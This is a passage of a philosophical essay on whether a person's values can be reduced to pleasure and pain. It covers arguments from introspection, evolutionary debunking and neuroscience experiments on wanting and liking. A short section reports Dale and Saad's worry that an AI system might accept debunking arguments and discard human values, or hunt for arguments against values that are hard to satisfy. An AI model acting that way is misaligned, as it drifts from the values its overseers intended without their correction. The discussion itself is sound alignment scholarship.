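It follows that something is good if and only if it is pleasure. Sinhababu has the unusual view that moral feelings such as hope and horror can be accurate, because they represent the world, as sight does. He compares them to pictures, which are accurate when they look like what they depict, and to empathy, which is accurate when one person feels what the other feels. Hope is pleasant, so by this standard it is accurate when it is about pleasure. Someone delighted by a famine misrepresents it, because delight is pleasant and the famine is full of suffering.

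This version deals with Moore better than Rawlette's does, because it makes "famine is good" false without making it a contradiction. But a person can't check its premises by introspection. The second premise treats the question of what people should feel as a question about which feelings resemble their objects, and the nihilist can ask why anyone ought to have feelings that do. Sinhababu supports the third premise by ruling out the alternatives. If accuracy depended on what pleases a person's culture, or on what usually causes pleasure, it would vary from one being to another, and he thinks morality has to be the same for everyone. Someone who doesn't already believe in a universal morality has much less reason to accept the premise.

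A different thought experiment about the nihilist imagines a "consciousness device" that lets one conscious being have another's experiences for a while. Someone who had only seen equally bright colours could use it to find out that some visual experiences are darker than others. Similarly, a being whose feelings had always been neutral could find out that some feelings are better than others, at least in the sense of feeling better. But a user who visited enough minds would come across a nihilist, whose pleasures might feel just like everyone else's. The user could learn that two people feel the same thing without learning which of them is right about its importance.

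The argument can continue as a bet. If suffering matters, someone who acts to reduce it is doing something important, and if nothing matters, they lose nothing important by trying. This is a fair reason not to live as a nihilist, but it isn't much of a reason to be a hedonist, because Wendell could make the same bet about autonomy. If autonomy matters, he does something important by freeing Phoebe, and if nothing matters, it makes no difference that he did.

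### Whether people experience other values as directly

Carl Shulman, the commenter who asked Müller for his standard of error, also questioned whether pleasure and pain are the only things that people experience directly as good or bad. He asked about anger and the sense of fairness. He also pointed out that when people picture an equal society, a variety of goods or a great achievement, they directly experience approval of it.

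Müller replied that anger is directly unpleasant, and that this is certain. But he said anger is also about something in the outside world, and the angry person could be wrong about it. A pleasure is about nothing beyond itself. He also said that values like equality need further justification.

The reply works against anger at a colleague over an insult that never happened, but less well against approval of an imagined society. A person who pictures a society in which everyone has enough, and approves of it, isn't relying on any belief about what exists. They can be as sure that this society seems good to them as they are that their own pleasure does. Even without a mistake about the outside world, something can seem good without being good, and this could happen with a pleasure as easily as with a picture of equality.

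Shulman found a similar difficulty in Müller's treatment of the self. People feel that they continue to exist from one day to the next, but Müller discards this feeling because he says our best theories show it to be an illusion. Yet he trusts the feeling that pleasure is good. His distinction between feelings that are about the world and feelings that are about themselves would explain why he treats the two differently only if the goodness of a pleasure is part of the feeling, which Shulman had already asked him to show.

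Sinhababu's version gives the hedonist a better answer, because it doesn't depend on approval being less direct than pleasure. The hedonist can accept that people experience equality as good and reply that approval has often been wrong. The Greeks who enjoyed the *Odyssey* presumably approved of Telemachus, and many people have approved of slavery. Evolutionary debunking arguments, which trace moral beliefs to causes unrelated to their truth, could also cast doubt on approval, as disagreement does.

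The philosopher James Hutton accepts that emotions often fail to fit the situations they are about, but he argues that a person can still reliably form moral beliefs from them. His solution depends on defeaters, which are reasons to stop trusting a belief. For instance, someone who is furious with a friend might realise that they haven't slept, and wait until the next day before deciding whether the friend behaved badly. The beliefs that remain after this checking could be true much more often than the emotions are fitting. If so, humanity's overall truth ratio may be a poor guide to that of a careful person. Extrapolation is meant to make people more careful in this way, so the unreliability of their present judgements doesn't show that their extrapolated judgements would be unreliable.

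The claim that at least one side of every moral disagreement is wrong is also a problem here, because it assumes that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Sinhababu says he is setting aside views that deny this. But some people who want to extrapolate values hold one of those views, that what is right depends on people's extrapolated values. On such a view, two people's extrapolated values could differ without either person being mistaken, so the amount of moral disagreement would be little evidence of how much moral error there is.

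### How reliable introspection is

Rawlette and Müller think people can't be wrong about what they are feeling now, and Sinhababu thinks people are usually right about it. People do make mistakes about their own experience. For example, many of us assume that our whole field of vision is sharp, but if we stare straight ahead while a friend holds a playing card off to one side, we usually can't tell which card it is.

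The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who is among the best-known sceptics about introspection, argued in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that it is unreliable. According to Sinhababu, even Schwitzgebel accepts that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. Sinhababu also thinks that in most of Schwitzgebel's examples, people infer what they are probably experiencing instead of introspecting. Sinhababu accepts that false expectations and extreme emotions can mislead people, but says that we still trust our eyesight even though it too can be wrong in bad conditions.

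The concession about serious pain helps this step a good deal, because someone passing a kidney stone isn't mistaken about whether it hurts. But the concession covers much less than a full set of values would require. People who derived all their values from pleasure and pain would also need to judge whether a sad film was unpleasant, or whether an evening with friends was more enjoyable than an evening alone, and they may be unsure.

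Being right about how a pain feels does not make someone right that it is bad. Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* argues that because introspection produces many true beliefs about non-moral matters, such as the belief that sounds have volume, we should also trust it when it produces the belief that pleasure is good. But he rejects a similar argument, made by some philosophers, that intuition is reliable in ethics because it is reliable in mathematics. He answers that a process can work well on one topic and badly on another. For example, testimony is generally trustworthy, but a compulsive gambler's testimony about the next spin of a roulette wheel is not.

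He can say that the cases differ because widespread disagreement shows that intuition fails in ethics, while he knows of no comparable disagreement among people who judge pleasure by introspection alone. Some people think that certain pleasures, especially sexual ones, are bad, but he attributes this to guilt or disgust that overwhelms their introspection.

Another problem with this explanation is that the belief that pleasure is good could come from a process Sinhababu himself considers unreliable. On his account, most moral beliefs come from feelings: people find it pleasant to think about something and conclude that it is good. People also find it pleasant to think about pleasure, so they could come to believe that pleasure is good in the same way. To rule this out, they would have to know which process had produced the belief, and Sinhababu accepts that people are bad at introspecting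 the causes of their thoughts. In a footnote, he says that when he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and becomes convinced again. We would expect this just as much if the pleasant taste were causing him to approve as if he were recognising goodness.

Illusionism about consciousness would weaken the argument more. Illusionists think that experiences only seem to have special felt qualities, because the brain falsely represents its own states as having them. An illusionist who burns a hand still shouts, pulls it away and badly wants the pain to stop, but thinks that no inner quality of painfulness explains these reactions. On their view, people tend to seek some states and avoid others, and they mistake this tendency for a quality of the states.

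If illusionism is true, Rawlette's argument fails at its first premise, because the quality she identifies with goodness doesn't exist. Müller can no longer contrast an outside world that might not be as it appears with feelings that must be as they appear. Sinhababu's argument would also be in trouble, because he considers introspection reliable about what experiences are like, and it would be systematically wrong about that.

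Even a milder view would cause problems. Some philosophers doubt that a feeling is a separate item, and think it would be different if the person's memories, expectations and reactions were different. A monk might sit without flinching through what most people would find agonising. He may have the same feeling as other people and react differently, or he may have a different feeling, but if feelings depend on reactions, these aren't two clear possibilities. The consciousness device couldn't settle the question either, because it might have to give someone the monk's reactions to give them his experience.

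A hedonist can still say that pain is bad if illusionism is true. They could redefine pain as the state people are in when they shout, pull away and want something to stop, and say that this state is what always mattered. That seems sensible in the case of someone with a burned hand. But it gives up the argument from direct experience, because pain would be another thing people redefine when their world model improves, as they might redefine affection or survival.

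Carlsmith observes that most people can't bring themselves to accept illusionism, and he doesn't blame them. His objections don't depend on illusionism. He grants that pleasures have a distinctive feel and that people are directly aware of it, but argues that it doesn't follow that pleasure is good.

### From "this is bad" to "only this is bad"

Suppose a person can learn by introspection that pain is bad. Müller would still count values with no basis in feelings as errors. Sinhababu more cautiously says we should doubt other moral facts rather than deny them. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* takes a position between these two, concluding that pleasure is "probably the only good thing".

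Even "probably" is hard to justify in this way. Sinhababu says phenomenal introspection can reveal only facts about experiences, not the rightness of actions or the goodness of anything else. We would therefore find nothing good about fairness through introspection whether or not fairness was good, so finding nothing is no evidence against its goodness.

The hedonist's best answer is that we shouldn't believe in things for which we have no reliable evidence, just as we don't believe in invisible dragons that nobody can detect. This is reasonable if people's judgements about fairness, knowledge and autonomy are worthless as evidence. If those judgements are only rather unreliable, they are still some evidence, particularly when careful people from different cultures agree. Sinhababu replies that people can agree because they share a bias. For example, nearly everyone may believe in caring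 for elderly parents because parents have so much influence over what children learn. Agreement therefore isn't proof, but the judgements would be no evidence at all only if shared biases explained all of the agreement.

Moral anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes, object that hedonists read too much into "pleasure is good". The phrase can mean that there is nothing wrong with pleasure, other things being equal, and that people often come to want it, which hardly anyone would dispute. It can also mean that everyone ought to value all pleasures, that more pleasure is always better, other things being equal, and that no experience without pleasure is worth having for itself. These stronger claims are about how to treat pleasure throughout a life, and someone could know exactly what a pleasure feels like without having an opinion about any of them.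 A person who would rather have a short, easy life than work hard for millions of years of bliss need not be mistaken about how bliss would feel.

The anti-realist also suspects that some hedonists too readily assume that other people share their reactions. The value of pleasure may seem to be part of the feeling to a person who finds that value obvious. But people who feel the same pleasures and have thought about them carefully still disagree about how much those pleasures matter.

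Hedonists can defend part of the stronger claim. Sinhababu says that when he considers a situation in which pleasure is increasing, he can come to believe that things are getting better, so introspection might support the view that more pleasure is better than less. He also thinks that a situation containing more goodness is by definition better in that respect. If pleasure is good, this gives people a reason to produce more of it. But he accepts that an obligation could conceivably outweigh good consequences, and nothing in the feeling of pleasure rules this out. Introspecting pleasures also doesn't support the claim that no other experience is worth having, because that claim is about all the experiences that aren't pleasures.

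When 80,000 Hours asked Rawlette for the best objection to her view, she said she feels strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She thinks this is probably just a strong preference, because she can't see how such value could exist or how anyone could know about it. But she also says that her failure to conceive of it doesn't make it impossible.

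If this step succeeds only in part, the tester has evidence that pleasure and pain matter, but no justification for discarding the person's other values. Carlsmith, who rejects the argument from direct experience, agrees that people have unusually strong convictions that pleasure is good and even stronger ones that pain is bad. Any extrapolation that left a person indifferent to agony would need a very good explanation.

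The difference can affect what a person ought to do. Suppose someone is 95% sure that pain is bad in itself and 30% sure that deceiving a friend is, and they are wondering whether to tell a lie that would spare the friend a mild headache. If they had deleted honesty from their values, they would weigh the headache only against the lie's effects on later feelings, and might well tell it. If they had kept honesty at 30%, they would also consider how wrong the lie would be if honesty does matter in itself, and might decide that preventing a headache isn't worth the risk.

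## Checking whether evolution explains away the value of pleasure and pain

When believers lose their faith, their new world model no longer contains the god they wanted to serve. A better model can also undermine a value whose object still exists. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. Baobabs still exist, and his belief may be true, but he would have held it either way, so he needs some other reason to keep holding it.

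The effect is easiest to see in terms of odds. After noticing that they believe a claim, a person should multiply their earlier odds on it by this ratio:

P(they believe it | it is true) / P(they believe it | it is false)

Suppose the man would have given the claim about the baobabs even odds before he considered his own belief. If he is nine times as likely to have the belief when it's true as when it's false, then having it raises his odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The pill makes him equally likely to have it either way, so he stays at 50%. Learning about the pill gives him no evidence that the claim is false, but it takes away the evidence he thought he had for it.

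According to an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection affected our values much as the pill affected this man. Hedonists sometimes use such arguments against loyalty, honour or revenge. They then have to ask whether selection also explains the belief that pain is bad.

### Street's argument

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires. Her argument has these steps:

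1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be good or bad.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has some relation to the independent facts about value, or that it has none.
3. If it has none, our value judgements could be mostly true only by an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it has one, the realist must say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those facts.
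5. This is a worse scientific explanation than one that leaves the facts out.
6. So realists must either accept that most of our value judgements are probably wrong or give up realism.

Street gives up realism. To support the first step, she asks why people everywhere tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. The opposite judgements are possible, but creatures that acted on them would have left few descendants. She thinks that selection worked on simpler inclinations, such as a chimpanzee's tendency to help another that has groomed it, and that our considered judgements grew out of these. She doesn't think it worked on the judgements directly, because culture probably explains most of the variation in who accepts them. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't their own, and Street suggests that if we had evolved more like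 lions, our ethics would have been very different.

For the third step, Street compares a realist who relies on selection to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist may answer that people can steer by thinking carefully. Street replies that thinking carefully about values means testing some value judgements against others, and selection has influenced all of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes extrapolation will discover independent facts about value. A person who knew more and reasoned better would still start from their present judgements, and might only make their mistakes more consistent.

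The fifth step depends on a comparison with reflexes. A hand pulls back from a hot surface because creatures with this reflex suffered fewer injuries. Similarly, judging that one should return favours may have led our ancestors to cooperate, which helped them whether or not the judgement was true.

Street thinks hedonists can't avoid the problem by identifying goodness with pleasure, because people have to use their existing value judgements to decide which natural property goodness is, and natural selection shaped those judgements too.

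She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and offers the argument as showing what would follow if they were roughly right.

### Debunking some values and keeping others

A selective argument would be more useful to a hedonist. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to solve a problem that troubled the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who found it equally reasonable to pursue only one's own good and to count everyone's good the same. They argue that evolution gives us a reason to prefer the second view. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why they would have equal concern for strangers, because an ancestor who did would have spent food and effort on the children of rivals. They attribute the belief in equal concern to a general ability to reason,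 and conclude that the evolutionary argument doesn't undermine it.

The principle of equal concern specifies how to count people's good, but not what that good is. As Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the principle has no content without a theory of well-being, and that evolution may also explain people's beliefs about well-being. They keep the claim that pain is bad but don't defend it separately.

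The philosopher Leonard Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, does defend it. He thinks pleasure and suffering reliably indicate how well the body is doing. Young mammals show distress when they are cold or hungry, and they survive because their carers recognise it. Katz suggests that if suffering really is bad, the same feelings could carry that information too. He thinks evolution may instead discredit the special importance people give to themselves and their own group, because children learn to distinguish themselves from others only after they have felt pleasure and pain.

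Street prefers explanations without independent facts about value partly because they are simpler. Katz replies that a brain state, the feeling and its value might be a single thing that people think about in three ways. If so, leaving out the value would not make a theory simpler, because the value would not be an additional thing.

These arguments need more support, because accurately sensing bodily damage doesn't amount to knowing that suffering is bad. The reply about simplicity would solve this problem if the feeling and its value were the same thing, but the argument from direct experience didn't clearly establish that they are.

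Katz also argues that denying hedonic reasons has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose a woman is so depressed that she wants nothing that treatment could give her. If all reasons come from desires, she has no reason to accept a treatment that would work. Extrapolation weakens this objection, because most people in her position would presumably want the treatment if they could think clearly about it. The objection still applies to anyone who would remain indifferent even with full information and careful thought. Katz concedes that he may only be replacing one evolutionary just-so story with another, and that the question can't be settled without a better scientific understanding of feeling and motivation.

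### Why pain is hard to exempt

Kahane thinks the selective argument defeats itself. If evolution can explain any belief about value, it can explain the belief that pain is bad, since, as Street remarks, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to disqualify a belief, the belief that pain is bad should be among the first disqualified. The beliefs most likely to survive the argument would be ones that hardly helped anyone reproduce, such as the belief that the best life is one of celibate communion with God.

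Kahane adds that concern for oneself could have helped our ancestors only if they also had some idea of what was good for them, such as avoiding injury. So selection must have favoured the concern and the idea together. Anyone who uses evolution to discredit self-interest has already accepted that evolution explains why people think pain is bad.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer might answer that the badness of pain is also evident to reason, but many people find it just as evident that they should put their own children first, and Sidgwick thought the same about self-interest. According to Kahane, appealing to introspection doesn't help much either, because we would expect evolution to make people believe that pain is bad whenever they feel it. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, finds egoism vulnerable to doubts about personal identity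 as well as to evolutionary ones. But the doubts about personal identity don't exempt pain from the evolutionary argument, and they don't count against loving one's children.

Skarsaune offers a more promising defence in *Darwin and Moral Realism*. Suppose that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain usually bad. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex and the welfare of their children pursued these things harder and left more offspring. Enjoying these things also led people to judge them good, and they were good because they were pleasant. Selection would then have produced mostly true beliefs in this area without giving anyone an ability to detect value. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony".

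If pleasure isn't usually good, or pain isn't usually bad, then many ordinary beliefs are false, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that army cooks have a reason to make the food tasty. Realists would then have to accept that these beliefs were false whatever they thought about evolution, so Skarsaune sees no harm in their admitting it.

This is a good answer to Street's claim that realists have only one way to connect selection with value. But it doesn't show that pain is bad, because it assumes so from the start. Similarly, the man who took the pill could say that if baobabs are native to Australia, the pill gave him a true belief. In Skarsaune's defence, people can't show that their eyesight is reliable without trusting their senses at some point, so if we ruled out all such assumptions, we would know very little. But Kahane points out that if hedonists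 may assume that pain is bad, other people may assume that parents should put their own children first, and evolution would have led parents to the truth about that too. Skarsaune himself mentions a similar defence of realism by the philosopher David Enoch, which assumes that survival is good.

### Whether pain is bad apart from our dislike of it

Street's further argument about pain depends on whether a sensation has to be unwelcome to count as pain. If it doesn't, a patient with a broken leg could take a drug that made him enjoy the sensation he used to hate, and he would still be in pain. Street finds it implausible that this sensation would give him a reason to stop it, although he would have other reasons to let the leg heal. If people could in principle enjoy pain, evolution would explain why almost everyone dislikes it.

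Suppose instead that a sensation has to be unwelcome to be a pain. Then pain is bad at least partly because of the sufferer's attitude to it, so its badness isn't independent of all our attitudes. Some patients report, after taking certain drugs or having certain operations, that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. Street thinks a parallel argument applies to pleasure.

Skarsaune objects that Street treats four things as one: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to escape it, judging that there is a reason to escape it, and judging that it is bad. An animal can dislike a pain without making any judgements. Realists such as Derek Parfit deny that the badness of pain depends on whether people believe it is bad. On their view, a patient in agony who sincerely said that his pain wasn't bad would usually be mistaken. But they never claimed that the badness of pain was independent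 of dislike.

The objection preserves realism about pain, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to base all other values on pain. If a sensation is bad because the person having it dislikes it, it is unclear why this dislike should count for more than their dislike of being deceived. Müller could repeat that only the dislike of being deceived is about the outside world, but he would still have to explain why that difference matters.

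### Motivated reasoning

Street says that her argument doesn't depend on Darwin, and that any good causal explanation of our value judgements would raise the same problem for realists. One such explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people believe something because it suits their desires. People usually test a belief by asking what they would observe if it were true. If torture is bad, they wouldn't expect to observe anything in particular, except perhaps that people hate torture and believe it is bad. So evidence probably didn't produce the belief, but desire may have, because everyone wants severe pain to stop and desires are known to affect beliefs.

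The explanation works less well for pleasure, because it isn't clear that people want pleasures to continue as they want pain to end. Even for pain, wanting it to stop is different from wanting it to be true that pain is bad. A woman with incurable back pain might be relieved to learn that her pain didn't matter, so wishful thinking should push her towards believing that. Perhaps she believes that pain is bad because this justifies things she already wants to do, such as asking other people for help. But parents have the same sort of motive to believe that their children's success matters. Motivated reasoning would then cast doubt on both beliefs, so it wouldn't favour pain over other values.

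An evolutionary explanation might not cast much doubt on the value of pleasure or pain. If our basic value judgements don't come from evidence, they may not be the kind of belief that can be false in the ordinary way.

### What this means for aligning a machine

Dale and Saad apply debunking arguments to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They think the arguments matter whichever values engineers choose. If a machine is meant to follow human preferences, people may prefer it to consider where those preferences came from. If it is meant to follow extrapolated preferences, debunking arguments may affect which extrapolations are coherent. Even if the arguments are unsound, they could matter because a machine might accept them.

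Keeping a capable machine ignorant of the arguments is unlikely to work, since their premises are scattered throughout its training data. Training it to accept them is also risky. Dale and Saad imagine a machine that correctly learns to reject prejudice in favour of our own species because it comes from tribal instincts. The machine might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. A machine that could change its values in this way might also look for arguments against whichever values were hardest to satisfy.

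They therefore recommend that machines err towards changing their values too little. People can correct a machine that has missed a good argument, but a powerful machine that accepted a bad one might do permanent damage. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument might persuade some members but would be less likely to persuade them all. Dale and Saad accept that this makes sense only where doing nothing is fairly safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

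By this standard, a machine shouldn't reduce a person's values to pleasure and pain, or disregard pain, because of a debunking argument. Dale and Saad note that a successful argument lowers confidence in a value without showing that the value is mistaken, so a machine that accounts for moral uncertainty could still give it some weight.

### How much better pleasure and pain do

For realists, evolutionary explanations give no reason to trust the belief that pleasure and pain matter more than the belief that love of one's family matters. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, it discredits both of these. Realists may be entitled to reply by relying on their firmest convictions, but that reply would protect both beliefs. Any stronger case for the value of pleasure and pain must come from other evidence, such as direct experience.

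The case for pain is stronger if what is good for people depends on what they would value after reflection. Street holds a view of this kind, and it fits with extrapolated volition. On this view, a value's origin doesn't discredit it, and a person loses the value only if they would give it up on learning where it came from. Skarsaune observes that people have rejected several of the tendencies that Street attributes to evolution. Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders matter less. It is much harder to stop thinking that a broken arm is bad. So the belief that pain is bad is much more likely to survive reflection than the desire for revenge or tribal loyalty. It is little or no more likely to survive than parents' love for their children, which few parents would give up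 after reading about kin selection.

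## Choosing which signal counts as pleasure or pain

Anyone who builds a person's values on pleasure and pain has to decide which states count as either. Suppose a smoker craves a cigarette, smokes it and hardly enjoys it. If craving counts as a sign of pleasure, the foundation of the smoker's values includes the cigarette as something valuable, but it probably doesn't if only enjoyment counts. People usually enjoy what they want, so most of the time the definition can stay vague. But philosophers have described cases in which one possible sign of pleasure or pain occurs without another, and neuroscientists have separated several of these signs in the laboratory.

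### Pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as an attitude

Massin begins *On pleasures* with a long list of pleasures, including entering a hot bath, winning at chess, receiving a gift, humiliating an enemy and finding the truth. He asks whether all pleasures have something in common apart from the name.

Felt-quality theories hold that all pleasures share a feeling, which philosophers call hedonic tone. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the dimension of pleasantness and unpleasantness along which very different experiences vary. Henry Sidgwick looked for such a quality in his own pleasures, from the intellectual to the sensual, and couldn't find one. A defender can answer that hedonic tone is like loudness, which a violin and a drill both have even though they sound nothing alike. Massin also thinks that pleasantness could vary in quality as well as intensity and still be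 a single property.

Chris Heathwood's encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* adds a different objection. It describes an imaginary creature that has the supposed feeling of pleasure but isn't attracted to it, and has the feeling of pain but isn't bothered by it. It seems odd to say that this creature is in pain. Attitudinal theories avoid saying so, because they count an experience as a pleasure only if the person likes it or wants it for itself. Derek Parfit held a view of this kind, on which all pains are unwanted when people feel them, and a pain is worse the more unwanted it is. Heathwood thinks attitudinal theories may help hedonists, who would otherwise have to say that an experience can improve someone's life even if she is completely indifferent to it.

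Parfit's account doesn't give Müller the foundation he wanted, one that no correction of a person's beliefs could remove. Suppose a runner has an ache in her leg, which she thinks comes from training and doesn't mind. Then a doctor tells her that it might be a tumour, and she badly wants it to stop. On Parfit's account, that desire makes the ache a worse pain. If the doctor is mistaken, a better world model would remove her belief and much of her pain with it. The tester then has to choose between the pain she has and the pain she would have if she were better informed. On a felt-quality theory, the ache could be the same throughout, with fear as a separate unpleasant feeling, but the fear would also depend on what the doctor said.

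An attitudinal theorist might count only whether people like or dislike how an experience feels, and ignore their attitudes to what it means. This would remove some of the dependence on beliefs, but people can't always tell the two kinds of attitude apart. Someone who enjoys a recital on what he thinks is a Stradivarius may not know how much he would still enjoy it if he learned the violin was a cheap copy.

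Attitudinal theories also weaken Müller's contrast between wanting, which can be mistaken, and liking, which can't. If a pleasure is an experience that someone wants for its own sake, then grounding values in pleasure still means grounding them in desires.

Massin defends a third kind of definition, in which a pleasure is a mental episode that is good in itself for the person who has it. A tester using this definition would have to know that an experience was good before classifying it as a pleasure, so pleasures could not serve as the evidence for what is good.

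### Separating wanting from liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson thought so too, until Berridge's experiments on rats gave results that didn't fit. They now think dopamine produces wanting, the pull towards a reward, rather than liking, the pleasure of getting it. They often put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to show that they mean brain processes, which an animal or person may not consciously feel.

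To test the older view, the researchers needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on wanting. A rat's food choices don't provide one, since a rat may leave food alone either because it dislikes the food or because it has no urge to get it. So the researchers run a solution into the rat's mouth through a tube and film its reaction. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after tasting sugar, but gape and shake their heads after tasting bitter quinine. Human babies also make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born.

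Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and gave 10 others an injection without the toxin. Many of the poisoned rats stopped eating, and the researchers kept them alive by tube feeding. To see whether liking remained when wanting had gone, they analysed only the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. Some of the rats had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the two brain regions most closely linked to reward.

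In the first experiment, these rats reacted to sugar and quinine as the healthy rats did. In the second, the researchers gave them a pleasant new taste and then a chemical that made them ill, and the rats switched from licking to gaping at that taste. In the third, the sedative diazepam increased their positive reactions, as it does in healthy rats. So the rats apparently still liked sugar and could learn new dislikes, even though they would have starved with food in front of them.

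The second experiment matters because the brainstem can produce the basic reactions by itself. A rat might lick at sugar by reflex even if the rest of its brain no longer registered pleasure. But earlier studies had found that rats can't learn to change their reactions once the brainstem is cut off from the forebrain. Since the poisoned rats did learn, their forebrains were presumably still involved. This doesn't prove that they felt anything, and Berridge and Robinson say that reward needn't be a conscious event.

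Wanting can also increase without liking. Electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, makes rats eat eagerly, but Berridge and a colleague found that it didn't increase their positive reactions to tastes. If anything, the rats reacted as though the food tasted worse.

Some people have behaved similarly. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient, known as B-19, who could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. He pressed it up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff took it away. Heath thought he was euphoric, but Berridge later noted that the stimulation seemed mainly to make him want more of it and to arouse him sexually without satisfying him. In the 1980s, doctors reported on a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that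 turned the dial. Her sensations were partly erotic but mixed with anxiety. Old reports of single patients can't establish that either felt no pleasure, but neither seems to have felt enough to explain such persistence.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) gives better evidence from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such things. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. The dose produced no pleasure they could detect, and they weren't aware of wanting it.

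The cocaine study is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer pleasure from behaviour. An observer who saw only the button presses would wrongly conclude that the users enjoyed the cocaine. A machine that learns people's values from their repeated choices would make the same mistake.

Some evidence from rats, however, suggests that blocking dopamine reduces liking. Rats lick sweet liquids in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when the liquid is less sweet. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that drugs that block dopamine also shorten the bursts. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives the usual reply that licking depends partly on wanting, because a rat has to approach a spout and drink. The reply is plausible, and the ratings from Parkinson's patients, who can say what they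 enjoy, make it more convincing than facial reactions alone would.

### Reward prediction error and the salt experiment

Some theories of learning suggest another candidate, the reward prediction error. This is the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. In the most common version, a learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation. When it receives a reward r and moves to a new situation, the error is

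δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation),

if we ignore any discount for delay. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to its estimate for the old situation.

If an animal expects nothing and gets juice worth 1, the error is 1. After many trials in which a tone comes before the juice, the animal expects the juice as soon as it hears the tone. The error is now 1 at the tone and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. Dopamine neurons behave somewhat like this, often responding more strongly to a cue for a reward than to the reward.

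If the prediction error measured pleasure, the animal would stop enjoying the juice as soon as it could predict when the juice was coming. Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness has the same problem.

The theory also has trouble explaining wanting. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a metal lever came out of the wall, they would get a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

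The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were short of salt, a state they had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active in general. A few days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction.

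Suppose the salt lever has a value of −1, salt is now worth 1, and the learning rule adds a fifth of each error to the rat's estimate. After one new taste of salt, the value rises to −0.6, then to −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18. Under this rule, the rat would avoid the lever until it had tasted the salt about four more times, but the rats in the experiment approached it before any new taste. *Reward Bases* (2024) explains this with a model that keeps a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weights it by the body's present need. The rat still predicts salt from the lever, and that prediction becomes attractive as soon as the weight on salt changes from negative to positive.

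The experiment separates wanting from what the rats had learned about past pleasures, but not from liking. Over 80% of the rats also made some positive facial reactions towards the end of the lever's appearances. When they finally tasted the salt again, they made 40 times as many positive reactions as on any previous day. Discussing an earlier experiment of this kind, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* says that a shortage of salt increases liking as well as wanting.

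Nobody could have learned from these rats' past reactions that they would soon like salt. Similarly, a list of things a person has enjoyed may be a poor guide to what they would enjoy now. The tester would also need to know how pleasure depends on the state of the body, and that knowledge is part of the world model, which may be wrong.

Dopamine does follow liking in some ways. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that a salty taste normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, but increased it when the rats were short of salt. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* (2025) reports that the dopamine response to a sugar solution changed after rats learned to dislike it. So a scientist could often use dopamine to guess whether a rat likes a taste. But rats with almost no dopamine still react to tastes as if they like them,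 so the liking doesn't consist of dopamine.

### Pain that doesn't bother people

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition that can follow damage to the insula, a part of the brain. People with it can tell that a pinprick is painful and say where it is, but they don't pull away, and some smile. Some drugs, including morphine, leave some patients still feeling a pain but no longer minding it, though morphine can also weaken the sensation itself.

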